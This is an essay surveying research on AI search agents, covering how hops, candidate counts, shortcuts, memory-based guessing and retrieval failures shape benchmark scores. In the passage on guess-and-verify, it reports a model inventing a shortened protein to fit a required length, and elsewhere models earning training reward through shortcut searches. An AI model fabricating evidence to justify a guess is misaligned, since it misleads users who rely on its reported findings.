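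If the agent can keep going until it finds all k targets in a list of N items, it will inspect (N + 1) × k/(k + 1) items on average. For the list of 200, that is about 100 items, or half the list, for one target and 134 for two.

(T/N)ᵏ has the same form as pⁿ, but k is the number of targets, while n is the number of hops. With one target, nothing compounds, and doubling the length of the list halves the chance of success.

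### Where the formula fails

Wu and colleagues tested the effect of k with Gemini 3 Pro, which had to find every target. The values in the last column come from the approximation, with T/N as the success rate for one target.

| Targets | Measured success | (T/N)ᵏ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.0% | 43.0% |
| 2 | 32.6% | 18.5% |
| 4 | 29.1% | 3.4% |
| 8 | 26.7% | 0.1% |
| 16 | 22.1% | less than 0.001% |

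The results don't match the formula, although Wu and colleagues conclude that they do. Success with sixteen targets is still about half of what it was with one, probably because T varies between runs. In some runs the agent obtains the complete list and finds all the targets, however many there are, while in others it finds only a small part of the list. When Wu and colleagues asked for the full list, the success rate was again 22.1%, which suggests that the agent obtained the whole list in about a fifth of its runs.

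Two published runs show the difference. In the successful run, the agent opened a single Hugging Face address that returned more than a hundred model names, and one of them matched. In the failed run, the agent had to find four of Google's code repositories. It took six well-known ones from its search results, tested their names and gave up. Wu and colleagues blame the incomplete list, but the code printed in their paper also contains four hashes that differ from those in the question, so even a complete list would not have helped.

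The main experiment has three tiers. Medium questions require seven separate lists, one of which contains the matching item. Hard questions apply the hash to a detail that the agent must look up for every item, such as the first line of each song by an artist. Extra Hard questions combine seven such tasks. The table gives the share of questions that each model solved at least once in four attempts.

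| Model | Medium | Hard | Extra Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47.5 | 32.7 | 20.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 30.0 | 36.7 | 6.7 |
| GLM-4 | 17.9 | 12.2 | 3.3 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 12.5 | 6.1 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.5 | 8.2 | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek-v3.1 | 10.3 | 14.3 | 3.4 |
| GPT-4o | 6.0 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 5.3 | 6.2 | 3.6 |
| Kimi-K2 | 2.5 | 10.2 | 0.0 |

All nine models did worst on Extra Hard questions. According to the paper's text, success also fell from Medium to Hard for every model, but four models (Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-v3.1, Qwen3-235B and Kimi-K2) did better on Hard. The percentages imply only about 40 Medium questions and 50 Hard ones, so some of these reversals may be chance, and it is also doubtful that Hard is harder than Medium.

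The formula gives no clear reason to expect that it would be. A Medium question has seven lists to search and therefore a larger N. A Hard question may have a shorter list, but each item takes more work to inspect, which lowers T. The agents also put different amounts of effort into the two. GPT-5 made about 110 searches and page visits per attempt on Medium questions and 24 on Hard ones.

### Depth and candidates as separate causes

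Wu and colleagues use their benchmark to argue that researchers should stop treating the number of hops as a measure of difficulty. Their example is a question about the profession of a grandfather of the first female Nobel laureate's husband. It takes at least four hops, but the agent has almost no candidates to choose between as it goes from Marie Curie to Pierre Curie to the grandfather. The chain branches only once, because Pierre Curie had two grandfathers. Each extra hop in such a chain adds one look-up, whereas the number of possible paths can multiply if every hop leaves many candidates.

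Accuracy often falls as search chains get longer, and one explanation is ambiguity. When several candidates fit a clue, the agent sometimes picks the wrong one, which lowers p, its success rate per hop. The chance of getting all n hops right is pⁿ, so even a small drop in p can greatly reduce accuracy on a long chain. On this account, having too many candidates causes the errors, and extra hops increase their effect.

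This is a good reason to measure the two separately, and Tang and colleagues also found only a loose connection between hops and accuracy. Depth can still matter, because an agent can fail at a hop with only one candidate if it misreads the page, can't open it or runs out of budget. These failures also compound over a long chain. Wu and colleagues did not vary the number of hops while keeping the number of candidates fixed, so their experiments do not test the claim.

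Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026) came closer to a controlled test in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*. They built ten imitation websites and 1,800 tasks, such as putting a product that meets certain conditions into a shopping cart. They placed up to three look-alikes alongside the right item. These matched it on every detail shown in the list of results, such as title, price and category. They differed only in something shown on the item's own page, such as the seller, so the agent had to open pages to tell them apart.

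For all six agents tested, the chance of settling on the right item fell steadily as the number of look-alikes rose from one to three. Agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 lost about 10% of their success rate, and the other four lost between 26% and 49%. The largest loss was close to the 50% expected from picking at random, which would succeed one time in two with one look-alike and one time in four with three.

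Chung and colleagues also found that success generally fell as the shortest route to the goal got longer. They report the effects of route length and look-alikes separately, so tasks with more look-alikes might also have been the ones with longer routes. Three look-alikes are far fewer than the hundreds of candidates a vague clue can leave. Still, the experiment shows that adding even a couple of plausible alternatives can hurt an agent's performance when telling them apart takes extra work.

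### From hashes to real documents

An obvious objection to VERITAS is that nobody needs to find a song by the hash of its first line. The clues in real questions suggest what to search for, and a large part of searching well is choosing queries that use them. A benchmark where this skill doesn't help can measure how well agents compile lists, but its scores may not predict how well they handle ordinary requests.

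Hashes also introduce other difficulties. An agent that finds the right song but copies its first line with different punctuation gets a different hash and fails. To stop agents from guessing repeatedly, Wu and colleagues let them run code only once per question, so an agent that discovers its list is incomplete can't collect more names and test them, though it would in normal use.

*MExAS* (Zhang, Roth and Wolfson, 2026) avoids these problems by using real documents and conditions that depend on meaning. An agent receives a collection of between 4,676 and 290,956 documents and must find every one that meets a condition, such as all medical papers that report a certain reaction to a drug. Usually 4% to 8% of the documents qualify. The documents already had labels from earlier datasets, so Zhang and colleagues could calculate recall exactly. They could also enlarge the collection without changing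 the task.

Two OpenAI models, GPT-6.1-Sol and GPT-6-Astra, found 80% and 84% of the right documents when they searched a tenth of each collection, but only 48% and 53% when they searched the full collections. Claude Opus 5.5 fell only from 84.2% to 81.2%.

On small samples in which half the documents qualified, all three models scored 93% or 94% on F1, a measure that combines recall with precision (the share of the returned documents that are correct), so judging the documents was not the main difficulty. The models differed in how much they read. The OpenAI models looked at a small sample, wrote rules to pick out similar documents, and ran the rules over everything else. In one search for contradictory statements, GPT-6.1-Sol never saw 98.9% of the documents. Using these rules, it found some of the answers but missed far more.

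Opus 5.5 usually divided the collection among dozens of copies of a smaller model, which read the documents in batches. On half-size collections, this cost about nine times as much as GPT-6.1-Sol's approach. A simple program that had a cheap model read every document cost less than a tenth as much as Opus 5.5 and achieved almost the same recall (80.8% against 81.9%), but more of the documents it returned were wrong.

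These results support the basic idea behind T/N better than the VERITAS experiments do. As a collection grows, an agent misses more if it reads a shrinking share of the documents, but not if it keeps reading nearly all of them. The exact formula still doesn't apply, because an agent that writes rules isn't sampling at random and can find documents it never reads.

### The cost of checking a candidate

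A large number of candidates is a problem only if checking each one takes a lot of work. *Wikidata Search Traces* (Chenene, Rosas-Hinostroza et al., 2026) defines the "candidate count" of a clue as the number of Wikidata entries that satisfy it on its own. For example, 2,331 entries satisfy the clue "took part in the 24 Hours of Le Mans" (a motor race). An agent that opens these entries one at a time will probably give up long before the end, but a short program can check them all.

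Chenene and colleagues compared these two methods on 50 multi-hop questions. In one condition, the model requested facts from the database directly, and every result went into its memory. In the other, it wrote code that made the same kinds of request and kept the results outside its memory until it read them.

| Model | Method | Average requests per question | Correct out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
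| gpt-6-luna | direct requests | 13 | 9 |
| gpt-6-luna | code | 15,575 | 19 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | direct requests | 45 | 20 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | code | 620 | 28 |

Both models did much better with code, although the questions and their candidate counts were identical. They also came across the right entry more often, in 35 runs instead of 17 for gpt-6-luna and in 39 instead of 27 for Qwen3.8-27B. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of making candidates easier to check, because the code condition also offered help with interpreting evidence and allowed far more requests. But it does show that different tools can make a question with many candidates much easier.

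Chenene and colleagues are cautious about linking the number of candidates to difficulty. Every system they tested did worse on multi-hop questions than on questions that named their subject, but the two sets also differ in other ways, and the researchers have not yet analysed accuracy by question structure. *FORT-Searcher* (2026) points out that the number of candidates left by a set of clues doesn't set a minimum number of look-ups either. A clue that fits thousands of people may take only one search to resolve if a single page combines it with another clue.

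## Why a question built to be complex can have a short solution

The number of hops and the number of candidates describe how someone built a question, but an agent never sees that plan and can reach the answer by any other search that works. *Dr. Free* (2026), a paper on search agents that train on questions written by a language model, gives some extreme examples from an earlier system, Dr. Zero. Dr. Zero's question-writing model produced questions labeled as having two to four hops, but the answer to each was in the passage the model had started from, so a solver with that passage needed no hops. The labels recorded the format the model had to follow. *Dr. Free* presents these questions as examples of failure, so they don't show how common the problem is.

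### The cheapest route

*FORT-Searcher* (June 2026, revised October) formally describes the gap between the plan and the search. It treats a question as a set of constraints, or clues, that the answer must satisfy. An identifying subset is a group of clues that only the answer fits, and it can be much smaller than the full set. An identifying route is a sequence of searches that yields enough evidence to single out the answer.

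Let cost(P) be the smallest number of retrieval calls that can supply the evidence for an identifying subset P. The cheapest route to the answer then costs

Q* = the minimum of cost(P) over all identifying subsets P

An agent that knows nothing in advance, and answers only when its evidence leaves one possible answer, needs at least Q* calls. The question writer's planned chain also identifies the answer, so Q* can't exceed the number of calls that chain takes. If each hop takes one call, a ten-hop plan guarantees only that the shortest route takes ten calls or fewer.

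For a given subset, the cost has a lower limit of its own:

cost(P) ≥ max(M(P), dep(P))

Here M(P) is the number of separate retrievals needed to collect the evidence in any order, and dep(P) is the length of the longest chain of searches where each needs the previous result. Six clues on six unrelated pages might have an M(P) of 6 even if the agent could look them up in any order. To make a question hard, a writer has to keep this limit high for every subset of clues that identifies the answer, because one subset with a low limit is enough to make the question easy.

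A particular model may also need fewer calls than an agent with no prior knowledge. If that agent needs D calls and the model saves U of them, the model needs D − U. U is hard to interpret because it reflects both what the model knows and how well it searches. Nobody can calculate Q* on the open web, because that would require checking every possible route.

### Four shortcuts

This invented question is designed to take four hops: *A baker founded the brass band of the harbour town where a former mathematics teacher set her second novel. Which school did the baker attend?* The agent is meant to identify the novelist, then the town, then the baker, and finally the school. *FORT-Searcher* describes four kinds of shortcut that could shorten the search.

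One page may confirm several clues. If the town has a local-history page that mentions the novel, the band and the baker's schooldays, an agent that finds this page has its answer after one search.

A clue may be nearly unique by itself. Bakers have probably founded very few brass bands, so a search for such a band could lead straight to the right man. The agent would then need two searches, one for the baker and one for his school, and could ignore the novelist.

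Names left in the question let the agent start partway along the chain. With the novel's title, it could look up the setting immediately and skip one hop, while the band's name would let it skip two.

The model may also have learned the answer, or something close to it, in training. If it learned about the baker, it can name him at once and search only for the school. The question remains just as hard for a model that didn't learn about him.

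The researchers built a system called FORT to write questions with fewer of these shortcuts. It tends to choose obscure subjects, as *LoHoSearch* does, and takes its facts from different pages. It also avoids facts that are too distinctive. For Marie Curie, it would use "worked at a university in France" rather than her Nobel Prizes in two sciences. Some clues combine facts that don't appear together on any page, such as the age difference between a person and their academic adviser. Finally, FORT removes names and blurs exact values, so that 1863 becomes "the second half of the nineteenth century".

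A search agent then tries to answer each draft question. One draft asked for the director of a film about business schemes. Its clues included the digits of the running time, which summed to 10, and an aircraft that the Soviet Union had shot down in the year of the film's release. The aircraft had taken off from an airport with four runways. The aircraft clues identified the incident and therefore the year, and very few films from that year matched the running-time clue. FORT changed the Soviet Union to "a certain country during the Cold War", removed the number of runways, and required only that the digits sum to a multiple of five.

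Blurring the clues too much can make a question useless, because they may then fit more than one answer. One draft about a murdered or threatened politician mentioned only "a certain European capital" and "a region", which also fitted someone else. Three annotators checked 50 drafts that the agent had at first failed to solve, and 72% had a unique answer. After FORT made the clues more specific, 90% did, so some of the remaining difficulty comes from faulty questions.

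The researchers removed three of the measures one at a time and tested an agent on 3,000 questions in each case. The agent solved 64.2% of the questions with every measure in place, 67.3% without the combined facts, 72.0% without the preference for obscure subjects, and 78.8% without blurring. Blurring had the largest effect, but it both hides searchable names and increases the number of candidates that fit a clue, so the experiment can't show how much of the 14.6-point difference comes from closing a shortcut.

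### When the answer first appears

Since Q* can't be calculated, *FORT-Searcher* looks for signs of a short route in the records of successful searches. It counts the retrieval calls and notes when the correct answer first appears, either in a search result or in the model's own text. It applies this test to 200 training questions from each of several open datasets.

OpenSeeker, one of these datasets, shows how far apart the two measures can be. Successful solutions took an average of 50.2 calls, but the answer had already appeared by round 2.5. With a weaker agent, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, the figures were 84.7 calls and round 9.3. The weaker agent's results on six of the datasets were:

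| Dataset | Questions solved | Calls per solution | Answer first appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoSeek | 97.5% | 20.6 | 5.7 |
| DeepDive | 94.0% | 47.7 | 15.5 |
| DeepResearch-9K | 49.5% | 47.8 | 3.4 |
| OpenSeeker | 67.5% | 84.7 | 9.3 |
| REDSearcher | 59.5% | 92.1 | 18.7 |
| FORT | 60.5% | 141.0 | 46.9 |

The number of calls is a poor guide to how long an agent takes to come across the answer. But an answer that appears early may still be hard to recognise. It may be one name in a list of fifty, and the agent may need the next forty calls to rule out the others. For example, DeepResearch-9K's answers appeared earliest of all in successful runs, yet the agent failed on half the questions. FORT's answers appeared 28 rounds later than REDSearcher's, but the agent solved almost the same share of both.

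When the answer appears is also only weakly correlated with the length of the longest chain of dependent searches. The correlation was 0.36 in 200 successful FORT runs and 0.31 in 200 runs from other datasets. An early appearance is best treated as a reason to inspect a question for shortcuts.

### What agents learn from harder questions

The researchers also used FORT's questions to train smaller models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model, solved the questions, and the smaller models learned to imitate 40,000 of its successful searches. Qwen3.5-4B, which has about four billion parameters, improved from 53.2% to 74.4% on BrowseComp.

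A small model can evidently learn a lot about searching from examples. It seems unlikely that 40,000 searches about obscure subjects taught it the answers to a fifth of BrowseComp's questions, so the gain probably comes from skills such as rewording queries, following leads and continuing after a failure. Its earlier score was therefore below what a model of its size can reach.

The overall gain of 21 points doesn't show how much removing shortcuts helped, because the model also had a strong teacher to imitate. A closer comparison in the June version used four training sets of 12,000 examples each. Solutions in two of the sets averaged 140 turns, but the answer appeared on average at turn 22.3 in the set from other sources and at turn 47.0 in FORT's. The models trained on them scored 49.5% and 52.9% on BrowseComp, respectively. The revised paper reports a similar difference at matched cost,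 60.7% against 63.9%. This advantage of about three points is much smaller than the overall gain, and a single BrowseComp run can't establish it firmly.

Test settings also affect scores. An agent that used up its turns could clear its memory and start the question again, up to five times in the later experiments. In the June version, restarts alone raised a fine-tuned 30-billion-parameter model's score from 55.9% to 72.2%. In the revised paper, training raised scores by 5.3 to 18.9 points when restarts weren't allowed. Comparisons with other developers' agents are even less reliable, because the settings differ and some developers don't disclose theirs.

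Kabra, Selvam and colleagues (2026) provide independent evidence in *PhantomEnvironments* that shortcuts can spoil training. They trained four small models on roughly 55,000 questions about fictional people, whose biographies a program had written from templates. The models therefore could not answer from memory, and they received a reward only for the final answer. Some training sets used plain chains such as "the sister of the friend of the parent of Alice", while others added comparisons or extra conditions about people's attributes.

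The plain chains produced most of the improvement on real questions, and the extra conditions made the results worse. Those conditions included rare attributes so distinctive that a model could paste the whole question into the search box and retrieve the right biography. The model earned its reward without learning to split a question into parts, and then did badly on real questions that required splitting. Adding conditions to make a question harder can therefore make it easier for an agent that searches for all of them together.

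Kabra and colleagues also tested the models on pairs of matching questions, one with real names and one with invented names. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B scored 17.7 on the real version and 9.9 on the invented one. After training in the fictional worlds, it scored 34.6 and 34.2, so it no longer depended on familiar names. Phi-4-mini also improved on both versions, but the gap between them grew slightly, from 7.0 to 8.4 points.

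### Guessing first and checking afterwards

Memory can change the order of a search as well as its length. A person usually works through the clues to find the next item, but an agent often proposes an item from memory and then searches for evidence that it is right. Tang and colleagues saw this pattern in their scientific database tasks and call it "guess-and-verify".

One task describes a compound A, then a compound B that occurs in a biochemical pathway of the Colorado blue columbine. The solver must find the mouse enzyme that produces B and give its length. The model's published reasoning never mentions compound A or the flower. Working from B's formula and the description of the reaction, the model considers cytidine diphosphate, finds a mismatch, and settles on a related compound, dCMP. It identifies the enzyme as deoxycytidine kinase and then needs only to confirm its length, which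 is 260 amino acids. The answer is correct, although the model skipped much of the expert's planned route.

The same habit can lead an agent to keep a wrong guess. In the task about a drug for sore throats, a model with search tools chose Nav1.8, a protein involved in pain, as the drug's target. The target had to have 604 amino acids, but the search results showed that Nav1.8 has about 1,956. The model then invented a shortened version of the protein with the required length. A model without search tools correctly answered prostaglandin G/H synthase 2.

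Tang and colleagues use this case to explain why search tools sometimes lowered scores, but the evidence for a general effect is slight. On the 39 database tasks, GPT-5.1 fell from 17.95% without search to 15.38% with it, and DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 20.51% to 17.95%, a difference of one task for each model. The two transcripts show that guess-and-verify happens but can't show how often.

*FORT-Searcher* roughly measures how often a model names the correct answer before any search result contains it. This happened in 31.9% of the weaker agent's successful runs on OpenSeeker questions and 10.7% of those on FORT's own questions. Human annotators checked 100 of the cases detected by the automatic test and confirmed 89. The measure misses guesses that the model doesn't write down, and it excludes wrong guesses.

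*LiveBrowseComp* tested the role of memory on BrowseComp more directly. Without tools, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the questions correctly at least once in four attempts, compared with 73% when it could search. In a separate test on BrowseComp-Plus, more than half of every model's queries contained key information that had first appeared in the model's own reasoning. This share grew as the search continued, so agents kept guessing after the start instead of just following the evidence.

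The researchers then removed every document that supported the answer and had the agents search the rest. The average score of six models, again with four attempts, fell to 6.2%, below the 26.1% they achieved without search. Agents had apparently given up correct guesses when they found nothing to support them. Giving up a well-founded guess is harmful, but some caution is reasonable after a search finds no support. The test doesn't distinguish agents that sensibly lost confidence from those that changed their answer because of a misleading page.

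Questions about recent events leave much less room for guessing. In *LiveBrowseComp*, where each question depends on a fact from the previous 90 days, no model scored above 2% without tools. With tools, the models scored 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp. In *EvoBrowseComp*, Wang and colleagues tested leading models on their own fresh questions, and the models scored below 11% without tools and below 50% with them. An agent that can't recall a likely answer has to find one, which probably explains a large part of these lower scores. But the new questions also differ from BrowseComp's in subject and wording, and some of BrowseComp's answers may have leaked onto the web.

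### Questions without hints

Even when an agent can't skip steps by relying on memory, the wording of a question can show it what to do next. *Demystifying Deep Search* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways to phrase a question whose answer is Graham Cornes, the Australian footballer and broadcaster.

*Who is the husband of the stepmother of the brother of Kane Cornes?* hints at the path. The agent can turn the sentence into three look-ups and carry them out in order. A question that hints at the target instead lists its properties, in this case a former footballer who presents on the radio station 5AA and is at least 20 years older than his wife, a Labor candidate in 2007. The agent has to find someone who fits. Song and colleagues place BrowseComp in this group. The version without hints is simply *Who is the father of Kane Cornes?*

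On the open web, the last version is also the easiest, because one search will probably find the father's name. Song and colleagues made it difficult by changing the documents. Their benchmark, WebDetective, uses a copy of Wikipedia without the direct link between the subject and the answer. A program finds the shortest remaining path through other pages, which here runs from Kane to his brother Chad, then Chad's stepmother Nicole, then her husband Graham. Each name along the path stays hidden until the agent has visited the preceding page. The question has only seven words, and its difficulty comes almost entirely from the missing links.

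The researchers kept a question only if Qwen3-235B failed to answer it without evidence, succeeded with the full chain of facts, and failed again when any one fact was missing. Human reviewers then accepted 200 of about 450 candidates. Most need two or three hops, but some can still be answered by a route other than the planned one. For example, the planned path to one compilation album goes from a novel to a single to the album, but an agent can also go from the novel to the band and look at the band's list of records.

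WebDetective scores search, use of evidence and refusal separately. To decide whether an agent had enough information, the graders check which pages it visited and ask the model about each missing fact separately. They also accept other sets of pages that support the answer. The search score adds some credit for correct answers that combine a short search with memory. The evidence score rewards correct answers on questions where the agent had the necessary facts, and penalises attempts that were wrong or unsupported. The refusal score is high if the agent declines to answer when, and only when, it lacks those facts.

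Song and colleagues tested 25 models with at most 40 tool calls. These are six of them, with scores out of 100:

| Model | Searching | Using evidence | Refusing | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-Pro | 78.0 | 49.4 | 9.4 | 56.0 |
| GPT-5 | 80.0 | 49.6 | 8.9 | 50.5 |
| Grok-4 | 77.5 | 56.2 | 37.6 | 50.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 76.5 | 48.5 | 28.6 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.0 | 24.2 | 6.6 | 21.5 |
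| Doubao-1.6-Flash | 57.5 | 19.5 | 54.0 | 13.5 |

With 200 questions, the margin of error on the share of correct answers is about 7 points, so the order of the first three models is uncertain. The gap between GPT-5 and Qwen3-235B is much larger. GPT-5 answered more than twice as many questions correctly, although their search scores are only 8 points apart. GPT-5 and Grok-4 answered the same number of questions correctly, but Grok-4 had a much better refusal score, which measures how well a model declines to answer when it lacks the facts.

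Song and colleagues report no scores for hinted versions of the same questions, so their experiment doesn't establish their conclusion that current systems are good at following a given path and bad at discovering one. They also attribute Qwen3-235B's low score to an inability to combine facts over several hops. Yet a version of this model answered every question in the benchmark correctly when given the full chain of evidence. In the search test, Qwen3-235B had the necessary facts for 72.5% of the questions, by the graders' count, but answered only 21.5% correctly. It could combine facts laid out in order, but usually failed when it had to pick them out of its own search record or recall them at the right moment.

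## Where the failure occurs: finding the evidence or using it

Qwen3-235B's results on WebDetective show that an agent can find the evidence it needs and still fail. Failures can occur at four points. The retriever may never return the needed page. The agent may see the page in a list of results but not open it, or read it but not use it. Or the agent may stop while evidence is still missing. All four produce the same wrong answer, so researchers have to examine the search itself to identify which one occurred. This is much easier if they know beforehand which pages hold the evidence.

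### Changing only the retriever

Chen and colleagues built BrowseComp-Plus to help distinguish failures to find evidence from failures to use it. For each BrowseComp question, they gave OpenAI's o3 both the question and the answer and asked it for web pages that supported every clue. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking the pages and marking the passages that justified the clues. The team kept 830 of the 1,266 questions. To add misleading pages, they split each question into about seven simpler queries and collected Google's results for them.

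Because the collection was fixed, the researchers could change the retriever and keep everything else the same. They compared BM25, which matches words, with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, an embedding model.

| Model | Accuracy, BM25 | Accuracy, embedding | Searches, BM25 | Searches, embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9 | 70.1 | 23.2 | 21.7 |
| o3 | 49.3 | 63.5 | 25.9 | 24.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 28.7 | 42.9 | 19.5 | 18.4 |
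| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0 | 28.7 | 7.4 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5 | 36.1 | 11.2 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6 | 35.4 | 10.4 | 8.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3 | 36.8 | 10.0 | 9.0 |

With the embedding model instead of BM25, all seven models gained between 10 and 22 points and searched slightly less. The models, questions and documents stayed the same, so the better retriever caused the gain. The gain was large enough that GPT-4.1 with the embedding model beat gpt-oss-120b with BM25, although GPT-4.1 scored only half as much as gpt-oss-120b when both used BM25.

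*AgentIR* (2026) describes a retriever that uses both an agent's query and the reasoning the agent writes before it. Tongyi DeepResearch, an agent from Alibaba, answered about 34% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions with BM25, 49% with a mid-sized embedding model and 66% with the new retriever. It averaged 33 searches with BM25 and 26 with the new retriever.

Conversely, making the evidence harder to match lowers accuracy. *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research* (2026) translated the evidence documents into other languages, and accuracy with the embedding model fell by 16 to 23 points. Agents generally searched more often but didn't recover the loss. Some of the loss may come from difficulty reading the foreign text rather than finding it.

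Chen and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 all the labelled evidence for each question, without making it search. It answered 93.5% correctly, compared with 35.4% when it had to search with the better retriever. Annotators confirmed that the remaining questions were answerable from the same documents. GPT-4.1 can therefore combine the facts for nearly all of these questions once someone has selected the evidence.

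The retriever accounts for only part of the 58-point gap. Supplying the evidence also spares the model from writing queries, choosing among misleading pages and deciding when to stop. Another part of the gap comes from showing the model only the first 512 tokens of each document, since for 13.5% of the questions no document had the answer in that portion. When GPT-4.1 could open whole documents, its accuracy rose from 35.4% to 43.6%, although it opened fewer than two per question.

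### From a list of results to an open page

*Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (Hsu, Yang and Lin, 2026) recorded what happens between retrieving a document and using it. The agent, Pi-Serini, has three tools for searching BrowseComp-Plus. The first runs a BM25 search, stores up to 1,000 results and shows excerpts from the top five. The second shows excerpts from further down the stored list, and the third opens a document.

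With GPT-5.5 as the model, the stored lists contained 94.7% of the documents labelled as evidence. The agent saw excerpts from 73.6% of these documents and opened or cited 58.9%. It answered 83.1% of the questions correctly. This is possible because an excerpt can be enough to answer a question, and a question may not need every document labelled as evidence.

Most of the loss in this setup comes after retrieval, but the 94.7% overstates the retriever's performance because it includes documents ranked too low to be much use, such as one in 900th place. In a separate test with GPT-5.4, lengthening the list from five documents to 1,000 raised the share of evidence it contained from 70.5% to 95.8%, but the share the agent saw never exceeded 74.7%. GPT-5.5 looked further down a list less than once per question on average. The evidence could have gone unseen because the retriever ranked the documents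 too low or because the agent didn't scroll.

Hsu and colleagues also found that earlier experiments had understated BM25's performance. BM25 has settings for how much repeated words add to a document's score and how strongly it corrects for document length, and the defaults suit shorter texts than these documents. On a sample of 100 questions, better settings raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 64% to 82%. On the full benchmark, GPT-5 scored 74.6% with Pi-Serini and BM25, compared with 73.0% with Chen and colleagues' agent and the embedding model, with the same judge grading both. The two agents differ in more than the retriever, but the results suggest that a low score with BM25 doesn't necessarily mean word matching can't find the evidence.

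How an agent reacts to a bad guess also matters. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 69.8% with Pi-Serini, 13 points lower than GPT-5.5. In the runs that Hsu and colleagues examined, GPT-5.5 tended to drop a candidate that didn't fit and return to the original clues, while Opus 4.7 often kept searching for more about the same candidate. This reasoning error led to a retrieval failure, as Opus 4.7's stored lists contained only 81.2% of the evidence.

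### Recall and accuracy across six agents

In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (August 2026), Liu and Zhu traced six agents through all 830 questions. Every agent used the same embedding retriever, received five results per search, and could open full documents. Each run could last up to 128 turns or 150 minutes. About three documents per question are sufficient to derive the answer, and "answer recall" in the table is the share of these that the agent retrieved. Context is the text in the model's memory at the end of a run.

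| Agent | Accuracy | Answer recall | Median searches | Median context (thousands of tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 | 74.1 | 78.7 | 14 | 52 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.2 | 78.2 | 22 | 68 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.6 | 75.4 | 21 | 72 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 55.2 | 63.0 | 19 | 66 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 52.2 | 64.2 | 30 | 84 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.0 | 52.0 | 33 | 86 |

For their main comparison, Liu and Zhu measured each agent's recall, the share of all labelled evidence it had retrieved by its 25th search. Across the six agents, the correlation between recall and accuracy was 0.99, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relationship. The correlation between average context size and accuracy was only 0.16.

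The second figure depends heavily on which average is used. Liu and Zhu used means, which a few very long runs can raise. With the medians in the table, the correlation is about −0.81, so agents whose typical run used more context tended to be less accurate. Either way, there is no sign that using more context improves accuracy.

The correlation of 0.99 is more stable, staying at 0.96 or above when Liu and Zhu resampled the questions and left out one agent at a time. But it doesn't prove that higher recall caused higher accuracy. A more capable model probably both writes better queries and reads better, which would raise recall and accuracy even if neither affected the other. A correct answer can also lead to higher recall, as when an agent guesses the answer from memory and then retrieves the page that confirms it.

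On 366 questions, some agents retrieved a document sufficient for the answer and others did not. Those that did were right 73.8% of the time, and the others 2.2%. Both groups had the same questions, so question difficulty can't explain the difference, but differences in the agents' ability and memory could explain some of it. In a statistical model that compared agents on the same questions, recall accounted for 56% to 60% of each stronger agent's advantage over gpt-oss-120b. The experiments that changed only the retriever are better evidence of cause, because they altered what the agent could find but kept the agent the same.

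### Sorting the wrong answers

Liu and Zhu call a wrong answer a "retrieval gap" if the agent never retrieved a document sufficient for the answer, and a "utilisation gap" if it retrieved at least one. Retrieval gaps made up 52% to 64% of errors for five agents and 48% for Kimi K2.6. In more than half of each agent's retrieval gaps, the agent found none of the labelled evidence, so it had been searching in the wrong area throughout.

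The split between retrieval and utilisation failures depends on how errors are counted. An error counts as a utilisation gap if the agent found even one answer document. This understates the role of retrieval, because other answer documents were still missing in 43% of gpt-oss-120b's utilisation gaps. Including runs that ended without any answer overstates it. When those runs are excluded, the retrieval share falls from 57% to 39% for Tongyi DeepResearch and from 48% to 24% for Kimi K2.6.

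Some apparent failures to use evidence may also be grading errors. Liu and Zhu compared the spelling of each answer marked wrong with the reference and estimated that up to a fifth of an agent's answers marked wrong were correct apart from their format. Similar spelling is weak evidence that an answer is correct, since different answers can be spelled alike, such as 1986 and 1987.

They attribute the retrieval gaps to poor queries, because agents using the same retriever differed by 27 points in answer recall. This shows that better queries help, but it doesn't rule out gains from a better retriever, and BrowseComp-Plus and *AgentIR* both show such gains.

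One question asks for the official bird of a state and gives clues about its capital, its population growth and its governor. GLM 5.1 took a clue about a neighbouring country to mean that the state could be outside the United States. It settled on Uttarakhand in India, made the other clues fit, and answered with the Himalayan monal. Kimi K2.6 checked one American state after another until it reached Idaho, whose bird is the mountain bluebird. The two agents made 38 and 37 searches. On other questions, GLM's habit of settling early on one candidate worked better. Overall, GLM solved 109 questions that Kimi missed, while Kimi solved 68 that GLM missed.

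### What a limit of 20 searches would cost

Between 78% and 94% of an agent's searches added no new labelled evidence. Some of these may still have been useful, such as searches that ruled out a wrong candidate. But wrong runs were about two to three times as long as correct ones, and the extra searching rarely led to the answer. Agents usually found all the evidence they were going to find within the first 25 searches.

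Liu and Zhu used the complete runs to estimate how limiting the number of searches would affect accuracy. They assumed that a limit of 20 would preserve a correct answer if the agent had retrieved a sufficient document by its 20th search or had never retrieved one. By this estimate, a limit of 20 would preserve 86% to 92% of each agent's accuracy, and a limit of 40 would preserve 97% or more.

These are upper estimates, because no agent ran under the limit. An agent that found a promising document at search 19 might have needed five more searches to recognise it as the answer. Hsu and colleagues did limit agents' time, on a sample of 100 questions. GPT-5.4 scored 82% with five minutes per question and 83% with an hour. It made only four more tool calls with the extra time, so it was usually stopping before time ran out.

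### The effect of a crowded context

Every search adds text to the model's context. In Liu and Zhu's runs, search excerpts took up 66% to 85% of the context, far more than the pages that agents had opened. Sánchez's experiment with clean and buried evidence had already suggested that extra material does harm. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026), a September study of 600 runs by a research agent in regular use, provides a more detailed measurement.

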